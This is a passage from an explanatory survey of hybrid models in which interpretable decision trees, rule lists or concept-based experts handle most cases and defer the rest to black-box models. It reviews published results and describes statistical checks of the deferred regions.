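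The real datasets seem fairly close to this situation, since questions chosen without the black box worked about as well as questions chosen with it. On these data, the boundary probably reflects the simple model's weaknesses more than the black box's strengths. But the evidence is indirect. CART-and-convert still uses the black box to relabel the leaves, and two trees with the same score can defer different people. Schwartz and colleagues leave measuring α on the real data for future work.

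The black box's errors can be unevenly spread. In tests by Heile and colleagues on bicycle rentals, XGBoost was wrong on 5.0% of all test cases but on 14.9% of the cases that a single tree deferred. Many of the same cases seem to be difficult for both the tree and the black box.

### When the black box is uneven

Schwartz and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 2,000 cases to show when the choice of questions does matter. Each case has a hidden class, and its label matches that class 75% of the time. The tree's inputs are 12 features that each match the class 65% of the time, plus a switch that is on for half of the cases. The black box is always right when the switch is on and predicts at random when it is off.

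The switch carries no information about the label, so CART gains nothing by splitting on it. CART-and-convert therefore produces groups that mix cases the black box always gets right with cases where it does no better than chance. PI-CART and exact search can split on the switch and defer only when it is on. Over 10 random draws of the data, both clearly outperformed CART-and-convert.

The black box is wrong on 25% of cases, all of them with the switch off. If the errors were spread evenly, half would occur there, so α is 0.125. The tree's features are equally noisy whether the switch is on or off, so the best boundary here shows where the black box is strong rather than where the tree is weak.

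Schwartz and colleagues have not found a real dataset that behaves like this. One could plausibly arise if, for example, a hospital used a black box trained mostly on data from another hospital with different patients. A developer who suspects a similar problem can try PI-CART alongside CART-and-convert with little extra effort.

### Multistage defer trees

A single tree may defer cases that another tree could have handled. Heile and colleagues therefore use several trees in sequence, which they call a multistage defer tree. Each tree predicts what it can and passes the rest to the next, and only the cases that the last tree defers reach the black box.

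Their main illustration predicts whether demand for rental bicycles is above the median, using a dataset of 17,379 records. A record goes through the model as follows:

1. It enters the first tree. Two of this tree's leaves defer, and the others predict.
2. If it reaches one of those two leaves, it enters the second tree, where three leaves defer.
3. If it reaches one of those three leaves, XGBoost makes the prediction.

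The two trees have 13 leaves in total. Five defer and the other eight predict, so the readable part is equivalent to a list of eight rules.

Adding a second tree can take fewer splits than enlarging the first, because the second tree receives the cases from both deferring leaves together. A single split can then apply to both groups, whereas a larger first tree would have to repeat it under each leaf. But the boundary becomes harder to read, because explaining why a record went to XGBoost means combining a path through the first tree with a path through the second. There are up to 2 × 3 = 6 such combinations, though some may contain contradictory conditions and match no records.

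Heile and colleagues choose questions with a method that looks further ahead than CART. It tries every possible first question, completes each resulting tree greedily and keeps the question whose completed tree scores best. It then repeats this on each side of the split. This would solve the two-valve problem, because checking one valve makes the other informative.

Each covered case has a training weight of (1 − μ)(1 + r)^(−k), where r is the case's distance from the deferred region, measured by the fraction of the data that lies in between. Suppose the trees defer only people under 30. If a quarter of the people in the data are between 30 and 45, a 45-year-old is at a distance of about 0.25. With μ = 0 and k = 4, that person's weight is 1.25⁻⁴ ≈ 0.41, compared with 1 for someone the trees defer. If the trees deferred only people under 30 in a category that this person isn't in, the distance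 would rise by 0.5 and the weight would fall to about 0.11.

During training, each tree defers to a temporary black box, but in the finished model most trees defer to another tree. Heile and colleagues tried retraining each tree against the trees that follow it in the finished model. This helped on tic-tac-toe but reduced accuracy on several other datasets, so they left this step out.

### How many cases still reach the black box

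These are some of the results when Heile and colleagues limited deferral to 25% of the test cases. The last column shows how much the selected models actually deferred, averaged over five splits.

| Dataset | Single tree | Multistage | XGBoost | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aging | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.0% | 0% |
| COMPAS | 67.3% | 66.9% | 67.6% | 12.3% |
| Bike | 93.5% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 15.4% |
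| California | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 21.1% |
| Spambase | 92.5% | 95.0% | 95.3% | 18.6% |
| Wine | 83.4% | 87.9% | 88.6% | 19.8% |
| Rl | 76.1% | 79.7% | 82.8% | 14.4% |

The method works well where a single tree is clearly worse than XGBoost. On Wine, it closes about 85% of the gap while sending a fifth of the cases to the black box. On Aging, where XGBoost has no advantage, the selected models defer no cases, as they should.

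The results on COMPAS are less reassuring. The selected models sent 12% of cases to XGBoost and were 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the tree that defers nobody. That difference is well within the noise, but the deferrals did not improve accuracy. The deferral rate also had a standard deviation of 11 points across the five splits, so the size of the deferred region depended heavily on which records were in the training set. With the limit lowered to 10%, the selected models deferred nobody on any split.

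At about 40% deferral, the multistage trees come within two points of XGBoost on all 25 datasets. The single tree is already that close on 17 of them without deferring any cases, so deferral is needed to meet this standard only on the other eight. The result there is strong, since seven of the eight come within two points even under the 25% limit. Rl is the exception. Two points can also be a lenient standard. On the phishing dataset, where the task is to recognize fraudulent websites, XGBoost is wrong on 2.7% of cases, so a model two points worse would make about 75% more errors.

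Heile and colleagues tested earlier hybrids, including Wang's rule sets, both versions of HybridCORELS and the lists from Frost and colleagues. None of these hybrids came within two points on every dataset without deferring most cases. The researchers also tested a logistic regression that defers when its predicted probability is close to 0.5.

The comparison probably favors the multistage trees somewhat. Heile and colleagues tried 2,520 combinations of settings for their own method and between 60 and 270 for each of the earlier hybrids. They gave HybridCORELS 10 minutes per run, while Ferry and colleagues had allowed an hour. They also wrote their own search for candidate rules for the lists from Frost and colleagues, because they could not find an exact description of the original. Schwartz and colleagues, who tuned those lists carefully, found them about as accurate as single trees that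 defer. The multistage trees still have an advantage on datasets like California and Wine, but its size is uncertain.

Heile and colleagues also used the test set to help choose the settings for every method. For each deferral limit, they discarded the settings that deferred too many test cases, then picked the remaining one with the highest validation accuracy. They justify this by pointing out that deferral doesn't depend on the labels, so the choice used no information about which test predictions were right. A developer won't have the future inputs, but this doesn't seem to matter much. When they used training deferral rates for their own method instead, the results were nearly the same on every dataset except one with only 108 cases.

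They also replaced XGBoost with a more readable fallback, an Explainable Boosting Machine, which adds up curves for single features and terms for pairs of features. This directly tests whether the deferred cases need a black box. On some datasets the Explainable Boosting Machine did about as well as XGBoost, so a fairly readable model could have handled the cases that the trees passed on. It fell clearly short on Bike and Phishing, which makes the case for a black box stronger there, at least until someone finds another readable model that does better.

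### When a tree stops being readable

The number of cases that seem to need a black box depends heavily on how large a tree people will accept. Heile and colleagues varied the penalty per split on the phishing data. In these results the deferral price is always 0.05, and the penalty is a share of the dataset, so 0.005 means that a split counts as much as errors on 0.5% of the cases:

| Penalty per split | Leaves in all trees | Deferred | Accuracy |
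|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 4 | 57.7% | 97.0% |
| 0.001 | 14 | 26.2% | 96.9% |
| 0.0005 | 41 | 23.3% | 97.0% |
| 0.0001 | 134 | 14.4% | 97.2% |
| 0.00005 | 218 | 8.8% | 97.0% |

Accuracy hardly changes, but deferral falls from more than half of the websites to less than a tenth. Most of the websites that the four-leaf model defers don't need a black box if 218 leaves are acceptable. The first ten extra leaves make the most difference, halving the deferral rate, while going from 14 leaves to 41 reduces it by only three points.

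Some researchers accept much larger trees. In *Interpret When Possible*, Li, Qi and colleagues propose a hybrid built around a single tree. Heile and colleagues describe this tree as complex, with 100 to 1,000 leaves, and say that it defers cases close to the decision boundary, where the prediction would change. A reader would then have to calculate a case's distance from the boundary, as well as follow its path, to know whether the tree defers it.

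Whether 1,000 leaves are too many depends on what the reader wants to know. To understand one decision, a reader only has to follow one path. In a perfectly balanced tree with 1,000 leaves, each path has about 10 questions, which most people could check. The tree that Schwartz and colleagues use to identify birds can have up to 256 leaves, but identifying the bird in a photograph never takes more than eight questions. Wang and Lin count conditions for a related reason, since they regard a single condition as the smallest piece of a rule that a reader has to take in.

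By this measure, the multistage trees are quite readable. When they defer at most 50% of cases, they come within two points of XGBoost on every dataset using an average of no more than 7.5 questions per case. On most datasets, an average of 5.5 is enough. The explanation for a case that reaches the second tree must cover its path through both trees. For comparison, a phishing case that reaches the retrained XGBoost passes through about 2,600 questions, spread over many trees whose outputs XGBoost adds together.

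An auditor who wants to know where the system uses a black box has a harder task, because they have to read every path that ends in deferral. Heile and colleagues' rule of thumb is that 50 leaves correspond to about seven questions per case. Seven questions are easy to follow, but 50 leaves already take some time to review. With several trees, the auditor also has to combine their deferring paths. With hundreds of leaves, the auditor could look up any individual case but would struggle to describe the deferred region as a whole.

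Neither Heile and colleagues nor Schwartz and colleagues tested whether people could read their trees, so there is no measured size at which a front end stops being readable. A few dozen leaves seems a reasonable limit if people need to understand the boundary, and a developer can allow more if they only need to explain individual decisions. Either way, the developer should report the deferral rate at several tree sizes, as in the phishing results, so that readers can see how much of the deferred region exists only because the tree is small.

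## Building a front end for images and text

A rule for tabular data can test a column such as age or prior crimes, but a photograph has only pixels, and a rule such as "pixel 40,112 is brighter than 0.6" means nothing to a reader. Wang and Lin accept that their rules and linear scores don't suit raw images or other data whose individual features have no meaning on their own.

The usual solution is a concept bottleneck model. A neural network first estimates properties that people have named, such as whether a bird has a black bill, and a second model then predicts the label from those properties alone. If the second model is a small decision tree or a set of rules, it can act as a front end and defer some images to an ordinary image network.

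The concept detector is a neural network, so it adds a second opaque part to the system, alongside the black box that handles deferred images. Even the images that the interpretable model covers pass through the detector first. At 90% coverage, people can follow the last step of 90% of predictions, but not how the detector identified the concepts behind them.

### Route, Interpret, Repeat

Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, start with a trained image network and replace it in stages. They first train a concept detector on the network's internal features and keep only the concepts it detects with a validation score above 0.7. Their method, Route, Interpret, Repeat, then works as follows:

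1. **Route.** A selector reads the concepts and gives each image a number between 0 and 1. Images that score 0.5 or more go to an interpretable model, and the rest move on.
2. **Interpret.** The interpretable model, which they call an expert, predicts the label from the concepts and gives its reason as a logical formula.
3. **Train a residual network.** The last few layers of the image network learn the difference between the network's output and the expert's, with the emphasis on images that moved on. The result is the black box for the next round.
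4. **Repeat.** A new selector and a new expert divide up the remaining images. The process stops when the experts cover at least 90% of images or the last residual network's accuracy falls below 70%.

In the first round, training minimizes

Σ π(c)·ℓ(f(x), g(c)) / Σ π(c),

where both sums run over the training images. Here π(c) is the selector's score for an image with concepts c, f(x) is the network's output, g(c) is the expert's output and ℓ measures how far apart they are. Coverage must also reach a set minimum. The formula rewards the expert for imitating the network, not for predicting the true label.

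Several experts can describe one class in different ways. To identify a bay-breasted warbler, one expert uses a solid belly pattern, another uses a multicolored back, and a third uses grey legs. A single interpretable model gave the same generic formula for every bird of the species.

Readers can follow each expert's formula but not the rule for which inputs it handles, because every selector is itself a neural network. A bird may fit one expert's formula and still go to another expert or to the residual network, so the formula alone isn't a sufficient explanation.

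These are some of the results. The bird and animal scores are accuracies, and the medical scores are AUCs.

| Data | Network alone | Experts, on covered images | Coverage | Whole hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (ResNet) | 0.88 | 0.86 | 90% | 0.84 |
| Birds (vision transformer) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Animals (vision transformer) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 94% | 0.94 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.92 |
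| Skin lesions (SIIM-ISIC) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 94% | 0.82 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.91 | 0.87 | 98% | 0.86 |

The whole hybrid scores two to five points lower than the network in every row. On the animal photographs, errors rise from about 1% to about 6%. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the experts don't hurt the network's performance, which is too generous. The experts' scores leave out the images they passed on, so the fair comparison is between the network and the whole hybrid.

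The experts did improve on older concept models, such as an ordinary concept bottleneck model, which identified 65% of the birds correctly with the ResNet. The networks in these tests date from 2015 to 2021, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

### The images left at the end

The last residual network receives the images that no expert handled, and it classifies them poorly. Ghosh and colleagues then gave the same images to the original network, which did about as badly.

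The leftover images were difficult, but they don't show a need for this black box, because it mostly failed on them too. The photographs may have been too poor for any model, or a better network might have classified them. This result doesn't show which, and the next section covers how to tell the two cases apart.

The table suggests that the boundary was misleading in the other direction too. With the vision transformer, the hybrid is two points less accurate than the network on birds. If the two do about equally badly on the leftover 5%, nearly all of that gap must come from the 95% that the experts cover, where the hybrid doesn't use the network.

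The training objective makes this possible because it selects images on which the expert can imitate the network, and an expert can do that fairly well while making a few more mistakes than the network. Unlike the region-by-region rule for the deferral price, the objective never compares the expert's errors with the network's. The stopping rule also makes a poor final residual more likely, since low accuracy is one of the two reasons to stop, but it doesn't explain why the original network failed on the same images.

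In another experiment, Ghosh and colleagues took the birds that only the last two experts covered and replaced up to 20 detected concepts with the true ones. Accuracy rose from 91% to 96%, so for some of the harder birds the formulas were adequate and the concept detector was wrong. A better detector would help with those birds, whereas deferring them to a black box would hide the detector's errors.

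### Chest X-rays and misleading backgrounds

A follow-up paper, *Distilling BlackBox to Interpretable models for Efficient Transfer Learning* (Ghosh, Yu and Batmanghelich, 2023), applies the method to 220,763 chest X-rays and five findings, including pneumonia and an enlarged heart. Software extracted 107 candidate concepts from radiology data, so radiologists didn't have to label them by hand. The interpretable experts covered 90% to 97% of test images. For pneumonia, the original network had an AUC of 0.79, the hybrid 0.78, and an ordinary concept bottleneck model 0.60. Again, the original network did poorly on the images that the experts didn't cover.

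Disease was rare in these data. For example, only about 750 of the 24,000 test images showed pneumonia. The first experts tended to cover every image with the disease, so the researchers set a separate coverage target for each class. Each target was the overall coverage target multiplied by that class's share of the images.

The share of X-rays that seem to need a black box depends partly on such choices in the setup. For fluid around the lungs, the original experiment used three experts and left 2% of images to the residual network, while the follow-up used five experts and left 10%.

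The researchers also had to adjust the boundary for a new hospital. When they transferred the model to X-rays from Stanford, they could leave the experts unchanged but had to retrain the selectors. They transferred only the first three experts, because the later ones handled harder images.

Readable formulas can still reveal a fault in the black box. In *Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a network on pictures in which waterbirds usually appeared over water and landbirds over land. The network was 96% accurate for waterbirds on water but only 67% for waterbirds on land. The formula for one misclassified waterbird included the concept "forest", which showed that the network was using the background.

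The researchers then retrained the network with layers that remove background information from its internal features. New experts were 89% accurate for waterbirds on one kind of background and 91% on the other, and their formulas no longer included the background. The similar accuracies are better evidence that the repair worked than the formulas are, because the method drops any concept that the detector can't detect well. After the repair, the detector could no longer detect backgrounds well, so they couldn't have appeared in the new formulas.

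The reported scores for the repaired hybrid are also inconsistent. Its accuracy is 92.1% on the worst group of birds but 90.2% on average, and accuracy on the worst group can't be higher than the average for the same set of birds.

### A decision tree that defers on concepts

Schwartz and colleagues replace the selectors and experts with a decision tree, so the boundary is readable as well. They tested it on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. One image network estimates 112 concepts, and a tree at most eight questions deep takes them as input. The tree either predicts a species or defers to a second image network, which works directly from the pixels and has 22.2 million parameters.

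This hybrid matches the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model whose second stage is a neural network with about 60,000 parameters, and its tree decides 57% of the photographs. For each of those photographs, a person can follow the tree's path to the prediction, which they couldn't do with the neural network's calculation.

This is the path for one bird that the tree defers:

```
black bill, black upperparts, breast not black,
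bill not all-purpose, grey back, forehead not grey,
dagger-shaped bill                                   then ask the image network
```

The image network correctly identifies the bird as a Belted Kingfisher. A Green Kingfisher gets the same first four answers but doesn't have a grey back. The tree identifies it correctly without deferring. A birdwatcher could compare each answer with the photograph.

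The other 43% of birds don't necessarily need the image network. There are at least three reasons why the tree might defer a bird:

- The tree may be too small. With at most 256 leaves for 200 species, few species can have more than one leaf, although males and females of a species can look quite different.
- The detector may have misread the photograph.
- The 112 concepts may not distinguish the species at all.

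Only the last reason requires information beyond the named concepts, and adding another concept might supply it. A developer could tell the three reasons apart by training a larger tree and by running the existing tree on concept labels provided by people.

The comparison also sets a fairly modest standard, because it shows the hybrid matching another concept model rather than the network that works from pixels. The 57% figure doesn't contradict the 90% to 95% coverage in the earlier bird experiments, because those used six experts with neural selectors and allowed a loss of accuracy relative to a different network.

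### When concepts carry hidden information

A concept detector usually produces a probability, such as 0.91 for "black bill". A model can use that number as it is (a soft concept) or round it to yes or no (a hard concept). Soft concepts can carry information unrelated to their names.

Suppose a detector gives "black bill" a probability of about 0.97 for Green Kingfishers and 0.91 for Belted Kingfishers. The yes/no answer is yes for both, but a tree that splits at 0.94 would separate the two species. Its path would show only the bill, so the reader would see a plausible reason for the split instead of the real one.

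Researchers call this concept leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

I(y; ĉ | c),

the information that the soft concepts ĉ provide about the label y when the hard concepts c are already known. If the exact probabilities add nothing to the yes/no answers, leakage is zero.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates leakage with artificial datasets whose concepts contain no information about the label. A model with soft concepts was still highly accurate, which only leakage can explain. With hard concepts, accuracy fell to about 0.5, the same as guessing.

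*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) explains that developers accept soft concepts because these improve the final predictions. However, soft concepts also make the concept predictions less accurate and correcting a concept by hand less effective. One cause of these problems is a list of concepts that leaves out something the task requires.

Leakage can therefore serve as a warning, because if soft concepts work better than hard ones, the list probably needs different concepts. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of predicting whether a digit is odd or even from two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", when the data contain no 4s or 5s. A developer could run the same check on a front end. If a tree defers far fewer cases when it reads probabilities instead of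 hard concepts, a missing concept probably accounts for some of its deferred region.

The bird tree takes hard concepts as input, so it can't use small differences in probability. The model it has to match uses soft concepts, which keep those differences. The tree may therefore defer in some cases because it lacks information that the other model gets through leakage.

Hard concepts solve only part of the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that leakage may occur with any form of concept. Leakage can improve accuracy, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) disputes the view that it is always harmful. But a front end has to give reasons that people can rely on, and they can't rely on a concept that stands for something other than its name suggests.

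Even without leakage, people can audit only part of such a system. They can read every path in the tree, measure how often the detector is right about each concept and check which concepts it found in any one photograph. But they can't predict which concepts it will find in a new photograph. The tree always gives the same output, which may be a deferral, for the same detected concepts, but two birds that look the same to a person may get different outputs because the detector found different concepts in them.

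Small detector errors also add up along a path. If each answer is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all eight answers on a path are right only 66% of the time. Schwartz and colleagues note that a path can be wrong about the bird even when it leads to the right species. In medicine, a doctor might then act on a finding that isn't in the image.

### Regions from the network's own structure

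So far, either a person or a trained selector has determined how to divide the images. *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) takes the division from the network itself. It applies to networks built from ReLU units, which output zero unless their input is positive, so each unit is either on or off for a given input. Among inputs with the same pattern of on and off units, the network reduces to a linear formula.

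A deep network can have almost as many patterns as inputs, so REALM simplifies it in three stages:

1. It trains a shallow network with one wide hidden layer to copy the deep network.
2. It groups similar on/off patterns into a chosen number of regions.
3. It fits one linear model per region. A separate linear model, the explanatory gate, learns to predict an input's region from its features.

In the main version, the on/off patterns determine the routing, and the gate is used only to explain it. Cheng and colleagues also tried routing with the gate, which made performance at most 1.6% worse on six datasets. A linear router apparently works about as well here as a neural one.

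On images, however, a linear router isn't necessarily readable, because its inputs are features that the network has learned and nobody has named. For handwritten digits there are 2,304 of these features, and the linear models keep nearly all of them. Any objection that a Lasso model with 303 coefficients is unreadable applies to these models too.

People can still look at the images in each region. One region contains strongly slanted 1s, and another contains thin, upright 1s. In a set of small color photographs, one region contains close-ups of dogs' heads, while another mixes white dogs on blue backgrounds with bluish trucks. These descriptions come from looking at examples, so a reader can't use them to predict which region a new image will fall in.

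REALM has no black box to defer to, and on tabular data it is less accurate than the strongest black-box models. Its typical error in predicting hourly bicycle rentals is 142, compared with 89 for XGBoost. A developer could still use its regions to build a hybrid, by comparing each linear model with the original network on held-out data and deferring to the network only in regions where it is clearly better. Cheng and colleagues don't test such a hybrid.

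### Rules about words

Text seems easier, because words already mean something and a rule can test for them without a concept detector. Wang and Lin tried this on 25,901 Yelp reviews of doctors. The task was to predict whether a review had received at least one "useful" vote, and about half had. Their rules use shortened word stems, such as "occas" for "occasion":

```
if       contains "wouldnt" and "ever" but not "left"
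or       contains "age" but not "worth"
or       contains "let" but neither "occas" nor "lab"      then useful
else if  contains none of "seem", "night", "cant", "saw"   then not useful
else     ask XGBoost
```

The rules decide 64.9% of test reviews, and the hybrid is 60.5% accurate. A linear version, which gives a positive weight to each word on a list, decides 51.7% of reviews, and its hybrid is 61.3% accurate. With 5,180 test reviews, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance, and both hybrids are only about 11 points better than guessing.

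Anyone can apply these rules, but it is hard to see why they should work, since containing "let" but not "lab" doesn't make a review useful. Both models may partly be measuring length, because a longer review is more likely to contain any given word. If so, a word count would be a more direct feature. The labels are probably noisy as well, because a recent review has had less time to collect a vote. The 35.1% of reviews that reach XGBoost may therefore include many that no model could classify from the text.

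Wang and Lin also predicted whether films would be profitable from critics' reviews. At low coverage, the rule-based hybrids were slightly more accurate than the black box alone. Wang and Lin attribute this to overfitting, since the black box used about 2,000 words as features and was trained on only 492 films. The test set had 124 films, so each film accounts for 0.8 percentage points of accuracy.

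### Deciding when to call a language model

A developer might want to use a large language model only for requests that a simpler system can't handle. One option is a cascade like those that Jitkrittum and colleagues analyze, which calls the larger model when the smaller one's confidence is low. A rule like "confidence below 0.8" is short, but the confidence comes from a neural network, so a person reading a request can't tell whether it will go to the larger model. The rule controls how often the larger model runs, but it doesn't describe which requests need it.

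Mixture-of-experts models, a common design for large language models, also contain routers, but their "experts" are parts of the network rather than interpretable models. Cheng and colleagues point out that the router and the experts usually train together, so the router can learn to do much of the prediction itself. That makes it hard to tell whether the router or an expert is responsible for a prediction.

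Word rules would let everyone see which messages go to the black-box model. A clinic, for example, could answer any message that contains "opening hours" with a fixed reply and send the rest to a language model. But the question "are you open on Sunday?" would also go to the language model, because it doesn't contain that phrase. Wang and Lin tested their word rules only with XGBoost and a small neural network, and the Yelp results give little reason to expect such rules to cover much open-ended text accurately.

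A front end could cover more wordings if a neural network labelled each message with a topic, such as "appointment" or "symptoms", and readable rules then used the topics. This design is another concept bottleneck, and the clinic would have to check the topic labels as carefully as the rules.

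## Checking the cases sent to the black box

Whether a front end tests words, concepts or columns in a table, a person can read from it where the black box runs, but not how well the black box does there. To find that out, a developer needs labelled cases that played no part in training either model, choosing their settings or drawing the boundary. The check has four steps:

1. Freeze both models and the boundary, since another equally accurate front end might defer different cases.
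2. List the deferred regions. In a tree, each deferring leaf is a region. A rule list leaves a single remainder, which the developer has to divide before looking at any outcomes. For the COMPAS list, it could use the three age groups: under 24, 24 to 30, and over 30.
3. Run both models on the fresh cases in each region, and record the number of cases, each model's errors and the uncertainty of the difference. In a tree, the majority label of the leaf can serve as the simple prediction. A rule list makes no prediction for its remainder, so the developer has to train a simple model on the deferred training cases.
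4. Sort the regions into three kinds:
   - The black box clearly wins. Its advantage exceeds the deferral price even at the low end of the plausible range.
   - Neither model does well. The black box has a high error rate and little or no visible advantage.
   - There are too few cases to tell. The plausible range includes both a worthwhile advantage and none.

If there are enough cases to show that the advantage is smaller than the price, the front end should take the region back.

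### The calculation for the loan example

In the loan example, the front end sent region C to the black box when the penalty for doing so was 0.05, and regions B, C and D when it was 0.01. Suppose the lender now collects 1,000 new applications with known outcomes and gets the same counts as before. In C, the simple model makes 60 errors on 150 cases and the black box makes 15, a gap of 30 percentage points. In D, the simple model makes 45 errors on 100 cases and the black box makes 43, a gap of 2 points.

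Cases that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the gap. Let p be the number of cases that only the simple model gets wrong, q the number that only the black box gets wrong, and m the number of cases in the region. The gap is (p − q)/m, and its standard error is

√(p + q − (p − q)²/m) / m.

The totals alone don't determine p and q, because they don't show how many errors the models share. If the errors are independent within C, the models share 150 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 6 of them. Then p = 54 and q = 9, and the standard error is √(63 − 13.5)/150, or 4.7 points. In D, independent errors would give about 19 shared errors, p = 26, q = 24 and a standard error of 7.1 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a rough 95% interval:

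| Errors the models share | Gap in region C | Gap in region D |
|---|---|---|
| as few as possible | 20 to 40 points | −16 to 20 points |
| as expected if independent | 21 to 39 points | −12 to 16 points |
| as many as possible | 23 to 37 points | −1 to 5 points |

In C, the black box clearly wins under every assumption, because even 20 points is well above either threshold. In D, chance could produce the gap under every assumption. Under the last row's assumption, the models disagree on only two cases and the black box is right about both. Two equally good models would produce that result a quarter of the time. A real lender can count p and q directly, so it needs no assumption. With yes/no outcomes, p + q is the number of cases on which the models disagree.

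The comparison between the two models in D is uncertain, but the black box clearly does poorly there. It made 43 errors in 100 cases, so its true error rate is probably between 33% and 53%, and neither model does well in this region.

Region B has the same 2-point gap as D, but both models do fairly well there, with error rates of 10% and 8%. If their errors are independent, the gap is between −3 and 7 points, which is too uncertain to justify deferral or rule it out. B would need about 1,600 cases before the interval around a 2-point gap excluded zero. Since a quarter of applications fall in B, the lender would have to collect about 6,300 applications in total.

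Many deferred regions are much smaller than this. One of the hybrids that Schwartz and colleagues trained on hepatitis data covers 66% of the 47 test patients and leaves 16 to the random forest. Even if the forest were right about all 16, its true error rate could be as high as 17%.

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many labelled cases are needed to certify that a model's error rate is below a limit in each of several groups. They study models that answer only when they seem reliable, but the same test works for a black box in a deferred region. A group passes if it has so few errors that this result would be unlikely if the true error rate were equal to the limit. With a limit of 10% and a 5% risk of a false certificate, a group with no errors needs at least 29 cases, because the chance of seeing no errors in 29 cases at a 10% error rate is 0.9²⁹,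 just under 0.05.

Real models make errors, so checking them takes more cases. If the true error rate is 5%, one group needs 179 cases for an 80% chance of passing. With fifty groups, each needs 450, because the 5% risk has to cover all of them together. If the true error rate is 9%, close to the limit, each of the fifty needs 13,407. A front end with a few large deferred regions is therefore much easier to check than one with dozens of small ones.

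### Why the training data cannot confirm the boundary

If the black box has memorized some of its training cases, the front end will tend to defer them. The noisier the region, the larger the black box's apparent advantage from memorizing can be. For example, if every outcome in a region is a coin flip, a black box that has memorized its training cases makes no errors on them, while the simple model is wrong about half the time. Because of this apparent 50-point gap, the front end defers the region whenever the penalty for deferring a case is below 0.5, even though both models are wrong half the time on new cases.

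Heile and colleagues, who warn about this trap, compare test errors on the two sides of the boundary for a single tree that defers to XGBoost:

| Dataset | Tree's error on covered cases | XGBoost's error on deferred cases |
|---|---|---|
| Pol | 0.1% | 6.6% |
| Phishing | 0.7% | 11.8% |
| Bike | 1.6% | 14.9% |
| Wine | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Jasmine | 14.0% | 32.4% |
| Heloc | 25.6% | 36.4% |
| COMPAS | 31.6% | 36.2% |

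The deferred cases are meant to be the hard ones, so memorization isn't necessarily the cause. Knowing the tree's error on the deferred cases and XGBoost's error on the training cases in the same region would help distinguish between the explanations. If XGBoost did far better on those training cases than on the test cases, memorization would be the likely cause.

As a remedy, Heile and colleagues retrain the black box with extra weight on cases in or near the deferred region. This doesn't seem to have made it more accurate. They ran the original and retrained versions of XGBoost on the same deferred test cases from ten datasets. Retraining changed accuracy by −1.7 to +0.4 points, and every 95% interval included zero. On the Adult income data, the interval ran from −0.5 to 0.1 points, so any improvement was probably small. On Jasmine, it ran from −7.3 to 4.0 points, which is too wide to show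 whether retraining helped. The retrained models did need fewer questions per case.

They computed these intervals with the bootstrap, which draws many random samples of the cases with replacement and recalculates the gap for each one. Each sample keeps both models' results for a case together, which accounts for errors the models share, so a developer can use the bootstrap instead of the formula above.

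A more direct remedy would be to draw the boundary with out-of-fold predictions, where the prediction for each case comes from a copy of the black box that wasn't trained on that case. Heile and colleagues tried this on six datasets. Accuracy was the same on one and slightly lower on the other five, with the largest drop, about one point, on the California housing data. This is some evidence that memorization isn't a major problem on those datasets, but it isn't conclusive, because the copies are not the same model as the final black box.

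Choosing the region with the largest gap from many candidates inflates the measured gap, even if the black box has memorized nothing. Suppose there are 50 candidate regions of 100 cases each, the two models are equally good in every region, and the standard error of each gap is 7 points, as in D. The region with the largest gap will show an advantage of about 16 points on average, purely by chance. On new cases from the same region, the gap would average zero.

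Priye and colleagues measured how much reusing data hurts in a similar problem, where a planner merges groups so that as much traffic as possible can pass certification. Given the true error rates, the planner certified 15.7 percentage points more traffic than a simple rule that balanced group sizes. When it estimated the rates and used the same data to build and choose the grouping, the average gain was only 0.5 points. In a separate comparison with a fixed set of candidate groupings, choosing on held-out data instead of the data used to build them added 4.8 points. The certificates used a third set of data.

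A developer who checks many regions on fresh data also needs a stricter standard. If 50 regions have no real gap and the developer uses ordinary 95% intervals, there is a 72% chance that the black box will appear to do better in at least one of them. Dividing the 5% risk by 50 solves this by widening each interval from 1.96 standard errors on either side to 3.29. The interval for C then runs from 15 to 45 points, still far above the gap needed to justify deferring to the black box.

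### Telling noise from complexity

When neither model does well, the outcomes may be too noisy to predict, or both models may have missed a complicated pattern. The same two explanations are possible for the photographs in the previous section that both the experts and the original network got wrong. Several tests can help to distinguish between them.

The most direct test is to compare cases with nearly identical features. If each case in a region has the less likely outcome with probability p, two identical cases have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p). The black box is wrong on 43% of D. If noise explains all of those errors, about 49% of matched pairs should have different outcomes. If only 18% of the pairs differ, a model with an error rate of about 10% might be possible. D has enough applicants to form 50 pairs, which would usually distinguish 49% from 18%.

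The test works best with few features. With dozens, an applicant's closest match may not be very similar, and real differences between the two will look like noise.

Another option is to train a larger interpretable model on the deferred cases. If it does better on held-out data, the cases were complicated, but a readable model can handle at least some of them. When Heile and colleagues replaced XGBoost with one more decision tree at the end of their sequence, the result was fully readable and, on most datasets, much better than a single optimized tree. On those datasets, additional trees could handle some of the cases that one tree would have deferred to a black box.

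Different black boxes can also serve as a test. Heile and colleagues tried several, including TabPFN, a neural network that its makers trained in advance for use on small tables:

| Dataset | Single tree | Random forest | XGBoost | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 67.3% | 67.4% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Heloc | 70.5% | 70.8% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Phishing | 95.3% | 97.2% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| Churn | 94.2% | 95.1% | 95.7% | 97.2% |

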